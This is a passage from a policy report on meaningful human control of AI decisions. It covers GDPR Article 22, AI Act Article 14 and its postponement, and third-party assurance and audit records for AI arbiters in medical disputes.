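The idea that such a person must have real power is called meaningful human control. *Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025) traces the term to a 2013 report by the campaign group Article 36 on British weapons. By 2014 the term was central to United Nations talks on weapons that select and attack targets without a human operator. It has since spread to medicine, driving and the courts.

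The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven gave the idea a theoretical basis in 2018, drawing on John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's account of moral responsibility. They set two conditions. The process that produces an action must respond to reasons for and against the action, especially strong ones. The process must also belong to the person who is to be responsible for the action, so that the action counts as theirs.

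Critics object that the term "meaningful human control" is too vague to serve as law. Liu and Xu report that it has no generally accepted definition and is not yet part of international humanitarian law. The United States has criticised it as subjective. Governments broadly agree that they want such control but disagree about what it requires in practice.

Whether an AI arbiter is compatible with meaningful human control depends on the definition. Liu and Xu hold that humans must make the final decision in high-risk tasks, and that an algorithm that overrules a human's correction defeats the purpose. By that standard, no program may rule against the dermatologist about a possible melanoma. The two philosophical conditions are more permissive. They could arguably be met even when the program has the last word, if its rulings respond to the medical reasons that the hospital cares about and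 identifiable people at the hospital take responsibility for how it works. Anyone who writes "meaningful human control" into a contract or a law therefore needs to say which definition they mean.

### What European law requires

Two European Union laws deal with human involvement in automated decisions. Article 22 of the older one, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way.

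The Irish Data Protection Commission's guide *Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling* lists three exceptions: explicit consent, necessity for a contract, and authorisation by EU or national law. An organisation that relies on consent or a contract must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express a view and contest the decision. Stricter rules apply to decisions based on health data, which require explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest, as well as suitable safeguards.

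The human intervention comes "on the part of the controller", the organisation that decides why and how to use the data. The patient can therefore demand that a person intervene, but that person may work for the hospital whose decision she is contesting. Article 11 of the Law Enforcement Directive, the parallel rule for police, uses the same phrase, as reproduced on the UK's legislation website (*CHAPTER II Principles*, 2020).

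The word "solely" in Article 22 is hard to apply to arbitration. If a human arbiter rules after a real review, the decision isn't solely automated. If an AI arbiter overrules a dermatologist, a human took part but had no effect on the result. The article doesn't specify how to treat that case.

The newer law, the AI Act, requires makers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively (European Commission, *Article 14*, text as of 27 July 2026). The people assigned to oversee a system must be able to understand its limits, remain aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system.

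Article 14 adds a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd against a database. Nobody may act on a match unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified it. EU or national lawmakers can lift this requirement where they consider it disproportionate in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, which are among the areas where a false match could do the most harm.

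If one of the two people confirms the match and the other does not, nobody may act on it, so the rule settles disagreements by default, without an arbiter. Suppose each person wrongly confirms 10% of false matches and correctly confirms 95% of true ones. If their errors are independent, requiring both to confirm lets through 1% of false matches and about 90% of true ones. This default makes sense if acting on a false match is much worse than missing a true one, but it would be dangerous for melanoma, where a patient can die if nobody acts.

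The two people don't have to be independent of the system's user either. Both may come from the same organisation, and one may be the person operating the system, according to a recital (an explanatory passage before the law's articles) reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya.

Article 14 does not yet apply. It was due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but amendments known as the Digital Omnibus postponed it. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) gives the new dates:

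| High-risk systems | New date |
|---|---|
| Systems for listed uses in areas such as employment, education and law enforcement | 2 December 2027 |
| Systems in products that EU safety laws already cover | 2 August 2028 |

A diagnostic program that counts as a medical device would probably fall under the later date.

Regulators also have to decide how to test compliance. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes a range from simple checklists to costly experiments on whether oversight works. A regulator could use a checklist to confirm that the program has an override button, or run an experiment to count how often dermatologists override deliberately wrong answers.

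Neither Article 22 nor Article 14 requires an independent arbiter. A patient can complain to a data protection authority or go to court, but either would mainly consider whether the hospital broke the law, possibly long after she needed the biopsy. The closest EU rule is Article 21 of the Digital Services Act. If a social media platform removes a user's post, the user can take the dispute to a certified body, which must be independent of both sides but can't impose a binding decision.

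### Ruling on a case and checking the whole system

An arbiter who sees one dispute at a time can miss a pattern. Suppose an arbiter sides with the program in 18 of 20 disputes and gives a plausible reason each time. Biopsies later show that the dermatologist was right in six of the 20, so the arbiter wrongly overruled her at least four times. Someone who reviews all the rulings together can discover this, but usually too late to help those patients.

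*Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method for such reviews. It defines a third party as anyone outside the team that designs, develops and deploys the system, so its reviewer is what this report calls an evaluator. The paper distinguishes assurance from an audit, which it defines as a check of a system's results for failures to comply, usually after the system is in use. Assurance also examines how people built and run the system, starts while the system is still an idea, and aims to help them improve it.

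The reviewer first identifies the people in six roles, from the leaders who set the goals to the members of the public whom the system affects. The reviewer chooses interview questions using a responsibility matrix, which shows how involved each role should be at each stage. The reviewer also collects data, code and documents, then grades the process and outcome of each aspect of the work separately, on a four-level scale from "lagging" to "industry-leading". The final report gives the whole system one of four ratings. The first is for systems that the reviewer did not get enough access to judge, so the report shows when secrecy has prevented a judgment.

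Kim and colleagues tried the method on two systems. The first was built to label business documents for a large private company, which abandoned it before putting it into use. Interviews with four employees showed that managers had pushed for the project to show that the company was doing something with AI, and that the team had hardly consulted the intended users. The second was meant to help a public agency allocate housing assistance and was still in testing. One user wanted to know how it affected people later on but had no way to find out.

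The trials show that interviews can uncover problems with who decided what, but not that the method improves systems. Kim and colleagues, who call their evidence exploratory, collected no data on how well either system performed and interviewed nobody who needed housing. A centre sponsored by PwC, an accounting firm that could profit from a market for AI assurance, helped fund the work.

Someone also has to appoint and pay the reviewer. One of six experts whom Kim and colleagues interviewed could not imagine any organisation they had worked with submitting to third-party assurance. If the hospital chooses and pays its own reviewer, the reviewer has a reason to be lenient. A regulator or insurer could appoint the reviewer instead, or require the hospital to publish the reviewer's report.

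An audit of who holds authority would need records that hospitals may not keep. The EDPS recommends that auditors examine how much people rely on a system's output, whether they form a judgement before or after seeing it, whether the interface gives them enough time and information to intervene, and whether their organisation encourages them to challenge it. Auditors have more to examine when an arbiter is involved.

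| What to record | What it could reveal |
|---|---|
| Each side's first answer, and whether it had seen the other's | Whether an agreement was independent |
| The evidence that each side and the arbiter saw | Whether the arbiter lacked facts that the losing side had |
| Who appointed the arbiter, for how long and at whose expense | A stake in the outcome |
| The ruling, the reasons and the time taken | Approval without real review |
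| Whether the hospital carried out the ruling | Whether the arbiter had any power |
| Each appeal, its result and how long it took | Whether patients could get a mistake corrected in time |
| What later happened to the patient | Which side was right |
| Every change to a cut-off or rule, and who approved it | Who controls the division of authority itself |

The first row matters because final decisions alone don't show whether people trusted the system or deferred to it, as with the officers who kept 95% of VioGén's risk levels. The last row matters because a vendor that adjusts its program's cut-off may change how many disputes reach the arbiter without anyone at the hospital noticing.

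The auditor should also follow up some cases that never reached the arbiter. In the first mole example, the dermatologist and the program agreed on 80 moles and were wrong about six of them. Following up every undisputed mole would be expensive, but the hospital could call back a random sample of those patients after a year, including a larger share of those at high risk of skin cancer.
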